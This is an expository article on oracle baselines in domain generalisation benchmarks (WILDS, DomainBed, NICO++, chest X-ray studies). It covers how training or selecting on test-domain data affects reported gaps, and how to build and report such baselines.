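# Training on the test domain in domain generalisation benchmarks: what oracle baselines do and do not measure

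## Domain generalisation, and models trained on the domain they are tested on

In machine learning, domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources, called domains, so that it also works on data from a domain that was not used in training. Each domain, such as a hospital, camera or country, has its own distribution over inputs and labels. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, treats five hospitals as the domains of a tumour-detection task and 323 camera traps as the domains of a wildlife-recognition task. Domain generalisation is useful in practice because nobody can collect training data from every hospital that might one day use a classifier.

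A domain generalisation method may learn only from the training domains, and researchers hold out the test domain to measure how well it generalises. Many benchmark papers also report an "oracle", a model whose training set included labelled data from the test domain. The oracle usually scores higher than the other models, and authors tend to treat its score as the best an ordinary method could achieve. Whether that is justified depends on what the oracle learned from the extra data.

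The usual procedure is leave-one-domain-out testing. Given a dataset with four domains, researchers train a model on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each domain has been the test domain once. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed for domain generalisation methods, and applied this procedure to seven image datasets.

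The plainest method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) from all the training domains and searches for the predictor f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on a single example. Nothing in the formula refers to domains. More specialised methods add something that does, for example a penalty when the network's internal features differ between hospitals. ERM has nonetheless proved hard to beat: in DomainBed's first release, none of eight specialised algorithms improved on its average accuracy by more than one percentage point when all of them followed the same rule for choosing hyperparameters. The term "transferred model" covers the products of all these methods. It means any model trained without data from the test domain and then scored on it.

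Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, treated four public chest X-ray collections as four domains. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which together hold about 441,000 images, used a third collection to choose among models, and held out the fourth, PadChest, for testing. They picked PadChest because it was the only collection from a hospital outside the United States and because earlier work had found it the hardest to transfer to. The network predicted eight diagnostic labels for each image, and they measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.

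ERM reached 0.862 on PadChest, while an oracle trained only on PadChest's own training split reached 0.894 and one trained on the pooled training splits of all the domains reached 0.900. The oracle gap, which is the oracle's score minus the transferred model's score on the same test-domain data, was 0.032 for the first oracle and 0.038 for the second. The gap was much wider for pneumonia alone, where ERM scored 0.718 and the two oracles scored 0.841 and 0.812. But the ERM score for pneumonia is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 over five repetitions.

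### Stable features and domain-specific cues

A transferred model can only succeed if something it learned in the training domains still holds in the test domain. Stable features have the same relation to the label in every domain, as the look of infected lung tissue plausibly does for pneumonia. The relation between a domain-specific cue and the label changes from domain to domain. ERM has no built-in bias towards either kind of feature, since using either lowers the average loss on the training data.

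Zhang and colleagues deliberately created such a cue in the X-ray data by discarding images until 20% of the men and 2% of the women in MIMIC-CXR had pneumonia, with 10% and 3% in CheXpert, and 5% of both sexes in PadChest. In one version of the experiment, the network received only the image, but inferring the patient's sex from it would still improve predictions in the training domains, though not in PadChest. ERM's AUROC on PadChest was 0.640, down from 0.718 on the unaltered data. The smaller training set may explain part of the fall, but the oracle trained on PadChest also had fewer training images and its AUROC hardly changed (0.841 before, 0.840 after), so the cue seems to be the main cause.

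In that experiment the cue hurt the transferred model and did not affect the oracle, but cues can also favour the oracle. If PadChest had contained a regularity of its own that predicted pneumonia, a model trained there would have learned it, while a model trained elsewhere could not have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they define their oracles, noting that the one trained only on the test domain is not an invariant model because it would learn whatever spurious correlations exist there.

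### How information about the test domain enters a study

There are four ways in, and researchers use the word "oracle" for more than one of them.

The most important use of the test domain in this report is as labelled training data. A researcher splits the test domain in two, trains a model on one part and scores it on the other. The training data may be only that part (a test-only oracle) or that part pooled with the training domains (an all-domain oracle).

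Researchers can also use test-domain labels to select a model. In oracle model selection, they train only on other domains but keep the hyperparameters or checkpoint with the best score on the test domain. The model still has to transfer to a domain it was not trained on, but it was selected using labels that someone deploying it at a new hospital would not have.

A third way to use the test domain is to train on unlabelled data from it. Someone may have thousands of X-rays from the new hospital but no diagnoses for them. Training on these images together with labelled data from elsewhere is called unsupervised domain adaptation, which is a separate field. In domain generalisation, training uses no images or labels from the new hospital.

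Pretraining is the least visible of the four. Image classifiers seldom start from random weights. The X-ray network above, for example, started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If the pretraining data includes material resembling the test domain, a model described as transferred to that domain has already had some exposure to it.

### From domain adaptation to generalisation benchmarks

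Papers reported results for a model trained on the test domain alongside the others before the current generalisation benchmarks existed. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) is a clear early example. Its network has a shared feature extractor feeding two classifiers, one that predicts the label and one that predicts which domain an image came from. During training, the gradient from the domain classifier is reversed before it reaches the feature extractor. This trains the extractor to make the domains harder to tell apart, while the label classifier keeps the features useful for the task. The unlabelled test-domain images affect training only through the domain classifier.

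They compared their method with two other models. A "source only" model was trained only on the labelled source domain, and a "train on target" model was trained on the test domain with its labels. With ordinary handwritten digits as the source and digits blended into colour photographs as the test domain, the source-only model scored 57.5%, their method 81.5% and the train-on-target model 98.9%. They also reported how much of the gap between the source-only and train-on-target scores their method closed.

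Ganin and Lempitsky called the train-on-target model an upper bound for adaptation methods, provided that labelled target data are abundant and the shift between the domains is considerable. With few labelled examples the train-on-target model may be poor, and with a small shift the source data may be nearly as good as target data and far more plentiful. In a side experiment on traffic signs in the same paper, a network trained on only 1,280 labelled real images made considerably more errors than one trained on those images and synthetic signs with the adaptation method. Training on the test domain alone therefore need not give the best model for it, though this result does not contradict the bound as they stated it, since the better network also had target labels.

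Domain generalisation benchmarks later included the same kind of oracle row, but did not always state its conditions. The comparison had also changed, because an adaptation method has the test domain's images and lacks only the labels, while a generalisation method has neither. The gap between the oracle and anything achievable is therefore probably larger for generalisation, although the row in the table looks the same.

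In the outlook section of their paper, under the heading "Is this as good as it gets?", Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask how the field could establish "upper-bounds on what performance is achievable out-of-distribution" by domain generalisation techniques. The questions leading up to this one show why they thought it was hard to answer. They ask why a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify cartoons. They also ask whether rotated digits have features that identify the digit and do not depend at all on rotation, and whether a neural network could express them. Training a model on cartoons does not answer the first question, because it shows only that a model can classify cartoons after training on them.

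### What researchers use oracles for

Oracles now do three different jobs in the literature, often in the same table.

One use of an oracle baseline is to represent the model that a deployer could train instead of relying on generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise this possibility as a criticism of the field's datasets, including those in their own testbed. Anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons, they argue, would find it easiest to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. A hospital that wants an X-ray classifier may be in a similar position. For this purpose, the oracle's training set should be about as large as the deployer could afford to label. Most deployers could not afford to label as many examples as a large split of a public benchmark contains.

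An oracle baseline can also serve as a control. Suppose a model scores well on held-out X-rays from its training hospitals and badly on X-rays from a new hospital. The new hospital's images may differ in ways the model cannot handle, or they may just be harder to read. Koh and colleagues argue for isolating the effect of the shift by keeping the test data fixed and varying the training data. They compare a model trained only on other domains with one whose training data included data from the test domain. If the test domain is harder in itself, both models score lower. This comparison requires a substantial number of labelled examples from the test domain, which researchers often lack. Zhang and colleagues use their X-ray oracles partly in this way, taking the oracle gap as a proxy for how much the test domain differs from the training domains.

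The third and most ambitious use of an oracle is as an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues make this claim modestly in the X-ray study, describing their oracles as "an informal upper bound" on what any of the eight algorithms they tested could achieve. They do not derive the bound, and they seem to concede this by calling it "informal".

Zhang, He and colleagues (a different group, despite the shared surname) make more use of this idea in *NICO++*. Their benchmark has more than 230,000 photographs of everyday objects and animals in 80 categories, and its domains are contexts such as grass, water, autumn or dim light. They regard leave-one-domain-out testing as a compromise that researchers made because datasets had few domains, so they hold out two domains at a time and train on four. Three runs cover all six domains used. They compared ERM with 19 other methods, and EoA (ensemble of averages)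 did best overall. They also trained an oracle on data sampled from the test domains, excluding the test images, so its score reflects knowledge of the domain rather than memorisation of those images.

| Test domain | ERM | EoA | Oracle | Oracle minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 81.89 | 82.88 | 91.18 | 9.29 |
| Rock | 79.76 | 81.86 | 89.98 | 10.22 |
| Dim | 72.42 | 75.83 | 89.29 | 16.87 |
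| Grass | 82.31 | 83.29 | 90.27 | 7.96 |
| Outdoor | 76.80 | 78.63 | 88.55 | 11.75 |
| Water | 71.01 | 72.80 | 86.23 | 15.22 |
| All test images | 77.08 | 78.88 | 88.99 | 11.91 |

*Accuracy in per cent on NICO++, each figure an average over three repetitions.*

The best method gains 1.8 points on ERM and remains 10.1 points below the oracle, from which the paper concludes that "the room for improvement is spacious". The oracle's accuracy varies by about five points across the six domains and ERM's by about eleven, so dim and watery scenes are especially hard only for a model that has not trained on such scenes. The oracle therefore works as a control here, but calling the whole gap room for improvement also assumes that a method could in principle close it without any images from the test domain.

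The paper does offer an argument for that premise. Its starting point is a theorem that places a floor under the test error of any model:

test error ≥ concept shift − covariate shift − training error.

Concept shift measures how far the correct labelling rule differs between training and test domains, and covariate shift measures how far the inputs differ. "NICO++: Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization" presents a theorem in which concept shift minus covariate shift sets a lower bound on the test-domain error of a model that fits its training data well. The estimated difference is positive on the other datasets examined, so such a model must make some errors in their test domains. On NICO++, estimated concept shift is 0.192 and estimated covariate shift is 0.338, so the bound is negative. The paper infers that the NICO++ domains share enough common knowledge for models to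 approach the oracle's performance. But error rates cannot be negative, so a negative bound places no limit on performance. The theorem therefore does not rule out closing the gap to the oracle, but it gives no reason to think that models can close it.

The size of the gap also depends on how the benchmark's designers divide the domains. In the preprint of the same paper, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) trained on six domains instead of four and tested on four others. The oracle scored 85.55% on one split and 86.29% on another, against 79.54% and 80.76% for the best methods. The gap was therefore about six points, compared with ten in the published version. The test domains also differ between the two versions, so the extra training domains may not fully explain the smaller gap.

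## How to build a test-domain baseline

The oracle gap depends on both how a benchmark divides its domains and how the researcher builds the oracle. The researcher has to decide how many labelled examples to train the oracle on, how to choose its hyperparameters and which examples to score it on. Few of these decisions have one right answer for every purpose, but readers need to know them to interpret the oracle's score.

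### Splitting the test domain

An oracle needs separate sets of labelled test-domain examples for training, choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training does not adjust) and scoring. A transferred model needs labelled test-domain examples only for scoring, but each one used to train the oracle leaves one fewer for scoring both models.

The scoring part must be large enough to detect the gap. An accuracy of p measured on m examples has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/m). At 80% accuracy, this is 2.8 percentage points for 200 examples and 0.6 points for 5,000. With 200 examples, a gap of three points would be hard to distinguish from noise. If the test domain is small, the researcher may have to choose between a weak oracle and a noisy score.

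Closely related examples should stay in the same part of the split. In Rotated MNIST, each domain contains handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The usual version builds every domain from the same 1,000 digits, so the test domain can contain digits the model trained on at another angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data, and divided the digits among the domains instead. Similarly, X-rays from one hospital patient should not appear in both the oracle's training part and the scoring part.

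With a random split, the oracle also trains on images from the same scanners and months as the images used to score it. That is reasonable if the oracle is meant as an upper bound, but a hospital that wants to know how well a locally trained model would do next year should score it on images taken after its training images.

### Choosing the oracle's training data

In the X-ray study, Zhang and colleagues trained both oracles with ERM. They call the test-only oracle OracleID and the all-domain oracle OracleMerged, and other papers may use these names.

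A test-only oracle comes closest to answering a question a hospital might ask about its own data, because no outside data affects the result. But it needs many labels, and with few, its score mostly reflects the shortage. An all-domain oracle can use fewer labels from the test domain because it also trains on the other domains. However, it has to fit several domains at once, and ERM weights each domain in proportion to its number of examples. PadChest has about 100,000 images and the two training collections have about 441,000, so if the splits were proportional, PadChest supplied less than a fifth of the pooled training data.

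The choice of baseline is wider in *WILDS*, because not every comparison there uses an oracle. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to measure in-distribution performance, which they compare with a transferred model's score.

| Setting | Training data | Scoring data | Datasets in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | Cell images, wheat heads, land use, poverty mapping |
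| Train-to-train | Training domains | Held-out data from the training domains | Camera traps, tumours, code completion |
| Average | Training domains | All subpopulations, averaged | Comment toxicity, product reviews |
| Random split | Random sample of all data | Another random sample of all data | Molecules |

*The five in-distribution settings in WILDS and where its authors used them.*

Test-to-test corresponds to a test-only oracle and mixed-to-test to an all-domain oracle. Both change the training data and keep the scoring data fixed. Koh and colleagues prefer mixed-to-test where feasible. They accept that it may underestimate in-distribution performance, because the model must fit the training and test domains simultaneously, but they also consider that requirement useful. If no single model could fit both, the shift would be intractable for that family of models, and it would make little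 sense to expect a domain generalisation method to overcome it.

The train-to-train comparison uses no oracle. The researcher scores the transferred model on held-out examples from its own training domains, then on the test domain, and compares the two scores. This requires no second training run and no test-domain labels beyond those used for scoring. However, the two scores come from different data, so a drop may only mean that the test domain is harder. Koh and colleagues consider this less of a problem for camera traps and code completion. They divided many cameras and code repositories between training and test at random, so the two groups should be about equally difficult. The tumour dataset has only five hospitals, so its training and test domains may differ in difficulty.

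The average setting is a special case of train-to-train for datasets scored by the worst result across many subpopulations. For comment toxicity, the subpopulations are comments that mention particular demographic groups. The researcher compares one model's accuracy on the worst group with its average accuracy. Many of these groups have too few labelled examples to train a separate oracle for each.

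In a random split, the researcher shuffles the data from all domains and divides them again, keeping the training set the same size. The model trains on test-domain data, as an oracle does, but is scored on a mixture of all domains, so its score is not directly comparable with a transferred model's score on the test domain. Koh and colleagues used this setting only for the molecular data, to stay consistent with an earlier benchmark.

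Of the five, only test-to-test and mixed-to-test give an oracle gap as defined here. An "in-distribution" score reported in a paper may come from any of the five. In six of the ten *WILDS* datasets, the main comparison does not score both models on the same test-domain data.

### Fixing the amount of training data

Koh and colleagues did not use test-to-test for any of their datasets because they could not make the training sets equal in size. A fair comparison would need as many labelled examples from the test domains as the transferred model had from the training domains, but the official training sets hold most of the available data. The X-ray study has the same imbalance, because its two training collections together are more than four times the size of PadChest.

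A researcher who still wants a test-only oracle can cut the transferred model's training set to the oracle's size, but the comparison is then between two models trained on less data than any that anyone would deploy. The researcher can also leave the sizes unequal and report them. This is often better for practical questions, because a hospital choosing between its own 5,000 labelled images and a public model trained on 400,000 faces exactly that imbalance. It is a poor way to measure the effect of the shift, since the transferred model's larger training set partly hides that effect.

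Size matching is easier for mixed-to-test. Adding labelled test-domain examples to the transferred model's training set would give the oracle more data, so a higher score could come from either the domain of the new examples or the larger training set. Koh and colleagues therefore typically replaced some of the training-domain examples with test-domain ones. This keeps the total about the same, so the models differ in where their examples came from.

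Replacement also has a drawback, because the oracle loses m examples that might have helped it. This should matter little when m is small compared with n, but when m is a large share of n, the researcher could run both versions and report both gaps. The difference between the gaps would show how much the size of the training set matters.

OracleMerged follows the other policy. Zhang and colleagues pooled the training splits, so OracleMerged was trained on PadChest images in addition to everything the ERM model was trained on. Their definition covers all the environments, which, read literally, includes the collection they otherwise used only for model selection. Some of OracleMerged's advantage over ERM on PadChest (0.900 against 0.862 AUROC) may therefore come from its larger training set, though this part is probably small because the pool already had over 400,000 images.

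The oracle and the transferred model should start from the same weights, because the starting weights also carry information. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much these weights contribute in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They took an image network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and trained it further on the training domains in two ways. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, while linear probing adjusts only the last layer and so relies more on the pretrained features. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles, linear probing did better, averaging 67.9% on the test domains compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning. On the sketches in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, linear probing reached only 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for fine-tuning.

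Fine-tuning regained its usual advantage on Office-Home (57.3% against 43.4%) when training started from weights learned on ImageNet images without their category labels. The study recommends using such weights, or random ones, to compare domain generalisation methods. A small gap between a method and the oracle baseline on photographs may therefore be due as much to ImageNet pretraining as to the method.

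### Choosing hyperparameters

The oracle can have its own hyperparameters or reuse those of the transferred model. Koh and colleagues tuned the transferred model on a validation set from domains that were neither training nor test domains, such as photographs from a third group of cameras, and used the same settings for the in-distribution comparisons. Settings that work best for transfer need not be best for a model trained on the test domain. Stopping early, for example, might keep a network from relying on cues that fail in other domains, but those cues still work for an oracle scored on the domain it trained on, so losing them lowers its score. Koh and colleagues say that their in-distribution results are slightly lower than they would have been with separate tuning, which makes the reported gaps slightly too small.

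An oracle that serves as a control can reuse the other model's hyperparameter settings, so that only the training data differ between the two. This also avoids a second search and the labels it would need. If the oracle is meant as an upper bound, it should have its own search on the validation part of the test domain, because the accuracy of an undertuned model is not an upper bound. The two searches should then be equally thorough. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, tried ten random settings for each algorithm, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried twenty.

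The selection rule for the transferred model deserves as much attention as the oracle's, because it also affects the measured gap. Zhang and colleagues compared two rules that need no PadChest labels. The first chooses the model with the best AUROC on held-out images from the training collections, and the second uses AUROC on Chest-Xray8, a separate collection from another hospital. For the eight-label task, the first rule gives the gap of 0.032 to the test-only oracle mentioned earlier. Under the second, ERM's score on PadChest falls from 0.862 to 0.845 and the gap grows to 0.049, although neither the shift nor the oracle has changed. Validating on another hospital's images therefore did not select a better model for PadChest, although the two ERM scores are close enough that chance may have played a part.

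### Repeating the runs and scoring them

Two training runs with the same data and settings give different models if the random seed differs, because the seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. The hyperparameter search adds randomness, since one algorithm may by chance get better settings than another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their whole study three times with new hyperparameters, weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. Zhang and colleagues repeated their search of ten settings five times.

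Yu and colleagues search ten settings once and then rerun the best one with two more seeds, so each combination of algorithm and test domain takes 12 training runs instead of DomainBed's 60. Their error bars therefore capture variation between seeds but not between searches. For a single oracle on one dataset, repeating the full search is often feasible, and the repetitions should include new splits of the test domain because the oracle depends on which of the domain's examples are used for training.

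Papers report the spread of these runs as either a standard deviation or a standard error, which are easy to confuse. With R independent runs, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √R. In the pneumonia task of the X-ray study, the standard deviation over five repetitions was 0.053 for ERM and 0.022 for the test-only oracle, which gives standard errors of about 0.024 and 0.010. If the runs were independent, the gap of 0.123 between the two methods is almost five times its standard error of about 0.026. The test-only oracle led the all-domain oracle by 0.029 on pneumonia and trailed it by 0.006 on all eight labels. Each of these differences is only about twice its standard error, so the five repetitions do not settle which kind of oracle is better on PadChest.

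Finally, the researcher has to score both models on the same examples. Training an oracle uses up part of the test domain, but the published score of a transferred model usually comes from all of it, so the researcher has to score the transferred model again on what is left. Koh and colleagues changed the wheat test set slightly for their mixed-to-test comparison, and ERM scored 49.6 on the changed set against 51.2 on the official one. Subtracting the official score from the oracle's would have made the gap 1.6 points too small.

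### Selecting a model with test-domain labels

Oracle model selection uses test-domain labels to choose a model but not to train it, so it is a different baseline from a test-only oracle despite the similar name. Its score was achieved by a model trained without test-domain data. A test-only oracle's score doesn't show what such a model can achieve, because it may depend on features that can't be learned from the training domains.

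The method needs a limit on how often the researcher may consult the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that without one, a researcher could train on the test-domain data. In DomainBed they allow 20 queries per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting. All models train for the same fixed number of steps, and each query evaluates only the final checkpoint (the saved state of the network), so researchers cannot use the test domain to decide when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the results a valid benchmark, and they ask researchers who report such results to disclaim them and state their policy for limiting access to the test domain.

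This rule may not select the best model. Access to the test domain makes the score optimistic, but the limit on queries can make it pessimistic. In DomainBed's first release, selecting models on test-domain data instead of held-out training-domain data raised ERM's average accuracy over seven datasets from 67.0% to 68.9%. On Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs from four locations, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. On Office-Home it fell from 67.5% to 67.1%, which is within the noise but shows that the "oracle" row need not be the highest.

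The clearest effect appeared on Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two classes and two colours. Shape predicts the label equally well in every domain, but colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, and usually disagrees with it in the third. Random errors in the labels make shape a weaker predictor than colour in the first two domains, so a network trained on them can predict their labels better by relying on colour.

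| Method | Held-out data from training domains | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent on Coloured MNIST under three ways of selecting the model, averaged over the three test domains, for four of the nine algorithms in DomainBed's first release.*

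Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to learn features on which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain. MMD and CORAL penalise differences in feature distribution between domains. With test-domain selection, IRM was 11.7 points ahead of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With selection on held-out training-domain data, none of the other eight algorithms improved on ERM.

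MMD and IRM beat ERM on this dataset even when researchers do not use the test domain to select the model. They do so under leave-one-domain-out selection, in which the researcher leaves out each training domain in turn and chooses the settings that do best on the domains left out. But these wins mean little, because both methods score below the roughly 50% that guessing would give and far below the 52.0% that ERM achieves with the simpler rule.

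A later and more serious exception comes from *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which argues that validation data from the training domains mislead model selection because they contain the same cue as the training data. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore rebalance the validation set. They first train a network to extract the features of each image that, together with its class label, help identify its domain. On Coloured MNIST, the main such feature is colour. They then pair each validation image with the image from the other class whose extracted features are most similar. A red digit from one class is paired with a red digit from the other, so colour no longer predicts the label well, and a model that relies on it scores badly.

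With this validation set and no access to the test domain, IRM's average accuracy on Coloured MNIST rose from 52.0% to 61.4%. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains, rose from 51.8% to 65.1%, and ERM from 51.5% to 58.2%. Both specialised methods were therefore ahead of ERM, though their accuracy on the reversed domain still varied by about five points between runs. When Li and colleagues balanced the training batches in the same way, ERM reached 71.2%, slightly ahead of IRM and VREx. So a method that succeeds only under oracle selection may have learned something useful that does not show up in ordinary validation accuracy, and a better selection rule can sometimes recover it.

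Oracle selection is harder to defend for comparing methods than for comparing selection rules. In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should not rely on it to compare algorithms, because algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks have more freedom to fit the test data. For example, a method with two penalty weights and a warm-up period has more settings to adjust than ERM.

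The argument is sound, but the paper's own results only partly support it. The paper reports results for 20 algorithms on four datasets, using either training-domain or test-domain data for selection. Switching from training-domain to test-domain selection raises ERM's average by 0.4 points and that of the paper's Hutchinson method, which has two penalty weights, by 1.0. Hutchinson ties with ERM under training-domain selection and ranks third under test-domain selection. IRM also has more hyperparameters than ERM, but it loses 2.0 points, mostly on one dataset. With a limit of 20 queries, extra hyperparameters can also be a handicap, because 20 random settings cover a large search space thinly.

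Test-domain information can also enter through settings that researchers copy from earlier work. In their main Coloured MNIST experiment, Hemati and colleagues raise the penalty weights from 1 to 91,257.18 at step 190 of 501, a value that came from an earlier grid search for IRM. IRM then reaches 65.6% on the reversed domain. In the runs by Li and colleagues, which drew hyperparameters at random and selected on training-domain data, it reached 10.2%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the networks differ. But Zhang and colleagues mention Coloured MNIST as a case where researchers used the test domain for model selection. If the grid search did so, every later paper that copies its settings benefits from test-domain labels.

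### Scoring each model on several test domains

Yu and colleagues share this concern, arguing that even when a benchmark forbids oracle selection, researchers can use knowledge of the test domain to narrow the range of hyperparameters in advance. The usual leave-one-domain-out procedure makes this easier because it permits different hyperparameters for every test domain. They propose scoring each trained model on several test domains instead, so that one setting has to work for all of them.

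To measure the benefit, they split the six domains of NICO++ into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They did the same with DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles. They defined leakage as the difference in accuracy between the setting that did best on the test domains and the setting they would have selected using validation data from the training domains. They then varied how many test domains the selected setting was used for.

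| Test domains | Leakage, selecting for one domain | Leakage, selecting for all three |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.04 |

*Average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from choosing hyperparameters on the test domains.*

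Arithmetic guarantees part of this result. Let a(h, k) be the accuracy of setting h on test domain k, with K test domains in all. Then

maxₕ (1/K) Σₖ a(h, k) ≤ (1/K) Σₖ maxₕ a(h, k),

because a single setting cannot do better on average than the best setting for each domain separately. Requiring one setting for all the domains can therefore never increase the leakage. The experiment adds the size of the reduction, which ranges from 35% to 79%. The absolute amounts are small throughout, at most 1.3 points, although Coloured MNIST shows that they can be much larger when a strong cue reverses.

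In their revised protocol, Yu and colleagues hold out two domains at a time on NICO++ and DomainNet. They keep leave-one-domain-out testing for datasets with four domains, where holding out more would leave too few to train on. They still select models on training-domain data, and the additional test domains guard against hidden oracle selection. Someone building an oracle baseline can use the same safeguard. If the oracle has separate hyperparameters for each test domain while the transferred model has to use one setting for all of them, part of the gap between them comes from that difference.

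### What a paper should state about its oracle

A reader can interpret an oracle's score if the paper answers these questions:

- Did the oracle train on the test domain alone or on a pool, and what share of the pool came from the test domain?
- How many examples did the oracle and the transferred model each train on, and did the test-domain examples replace others or come on top of them?
- How did the researchers split the test domain, how large is the scoring part, and did related examples stay together?
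- From which pretrained weights did each model start?
- Which data selected the hyperparameters and checkpoint of each model, and how many settings did the researchers try?
- How many times did they repeat the procedure, what changed between repetitions, and is the reported spread a standard deviation or a standard error?
- Do both scores come from the same test-domain examples?
- Did test-domain labels influence the transferred model, through selection, the search range or inherited settings, and what limited their use?

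## Separating the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test domain

Of the three uses of an oracle, its use as a control is the best justified, because it does not require the oracle's score to be an upper bound. A researcher can use the control to calculate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the shift and how much from a harder test domain. For example, a classifier's accuracy might drop from 90% on held-out images from its training hospitals to 60% on images from a new hospital.

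### Dividing the drop

Write A(P, Q) for the accuracy of a model trained on P and scored on held-out data from Q. The drop from 90% to 60% is A(train, train) − A(train, test). Adding and subtracting the score of a test-only oracle, A(test, test), gives

A(train, train) − A(train, test) = [A(test, test) − A(train, test)] + [A(train, train) − A(test, test)].

The first bracket is the oracle gap, which measures the effect of the shift. The second bracket compares two models, each tested on the domain it was trained on, so it measures how much harder the test domain is.

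If the oracle, which is trained on the new hospital's own images, scores 70% there, it recovers only 10 of the 30 points lost. Those 10 points are due to the shift, and the other 20 are due to the difficulty of the new hospital's images.

Differences in difficulty can also hide the effect of a shift. Suppose a model scores 80% in its training domains and 78% in a new domain, where the oracle reaches 92%. The shift lowers the model's accuracy by 14 points, but the score drops by only 2 because the new domain is 12 points easier.

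The identity holds for any three numbers, so mistakes come from how researchers estimate and interpret them. If the oracle in the first example had too few training images and scored 65%, five points of the drop would count as difficulty instead of shift, although neither hospital had changed. A cue that exists only in the test domain has the opposite effect, because it raises the oracle's score and makes the shift's effect look larger. A mixed-to-test comparison uses A(mixed, test) in place of A(test, test), which may make the shift's effect look smaller.

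Difficulty in this sense is the error that remains after training on the domain itself, for a given kind of model and amount of data. Blurred images, ambiguous cases and wrong labels contribute to it. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) uses the word differently, giving each test image a confusion score based on a model's class probabilities. Shifted test sets had higher average scores than the ordinary test set, and error rates rose with the score, so the paper identifies the larger share of confusing images as a major source of the drop in accuracy.

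But an image may be confusing only because of what the network learned in training. A network trained on images where the sea mostly appears behind ships may classify a bird over the sea as a ship, while a network trained on many seabirds would easily classify it correctly. In the identity, that image adds to the shift rather than the difficulty. A high confusion score therefore does not show that the test domain is harder in itself.

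### Wheat fields and the *WILDS* scores

Koh and colleagues illustrate the problem with the task of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields, using training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat varieties, lighting and growing conditions differ between the two. Farmers also grow wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to detect. If the North American fields were denser, a model trained in Europe would do worse there, but so would a model trained in North America. Comparing the European model's scores on the two continents would then overstate the effect of the shift.

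In the mixed-to-test comparison for wheat, the model trained on a mixture scored 63.3% and the transferred model scored 49.6%, so at least some of the transferred model's errors come from its training data.

| Dataset | What separates the domains | Comparison | In-distribution score | Transferred score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Experimental batch | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 (0.2) | 29.9 (0.4) | 9.9 |
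| GlobalWheat (wheat heads) | Place and time | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 (1.7) | 49.6 (1.9) | 13.7 |
| FMoW (land use) | Year and region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 (0.9) | 32.3 (1.3) | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap (asset wealth) | Country, urban or rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.15 |
| iWildCam (animal species) | Camera | Train-to-train | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | Hospital | Train-to-train | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) | 22.9 |
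| Py150 (code completion) | Code repository | Train-to-train | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) | 7.5 |

*ERM scores for seven WILDS datasets, with standard deviations over at least three runs in brackets. PovertyMap uses a correlation, iWildCam an F1 score averaged over species, and the others accuracy in per cent.*

The gap is easier to interpret alongside the errors that remain. In RxRx1, the model has to identify from a microscope image which gene researchers perturbed in the cells. The transferred model gets 70.1% of the test images wrong, and the mixed-to-test model, whose training data include the test batches, still gets 60.2% wrong. The shift between batches clearly lowers accuracy, but most of the errors remain with mixed-to-test training. A reader who saw only the transferred model's accuracy of 29.9% might attribute far more of the errors to the shift than it caused.

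The two satellite datasets need more care because their scores come from the worst subpopulation. FMoW uses the region with the lowest accuracy, and PovertyMap uses the lower of the urban and rural correlations. The two models may do worst on different subpopulations, so the gap may compare scores on different images. In FMoW, the differences between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years, which suggests that the worst region was not simply hard all along. The PovertyMap gap is the noisiest of the four. With three independent runs per model, it would be about three times its standard error.

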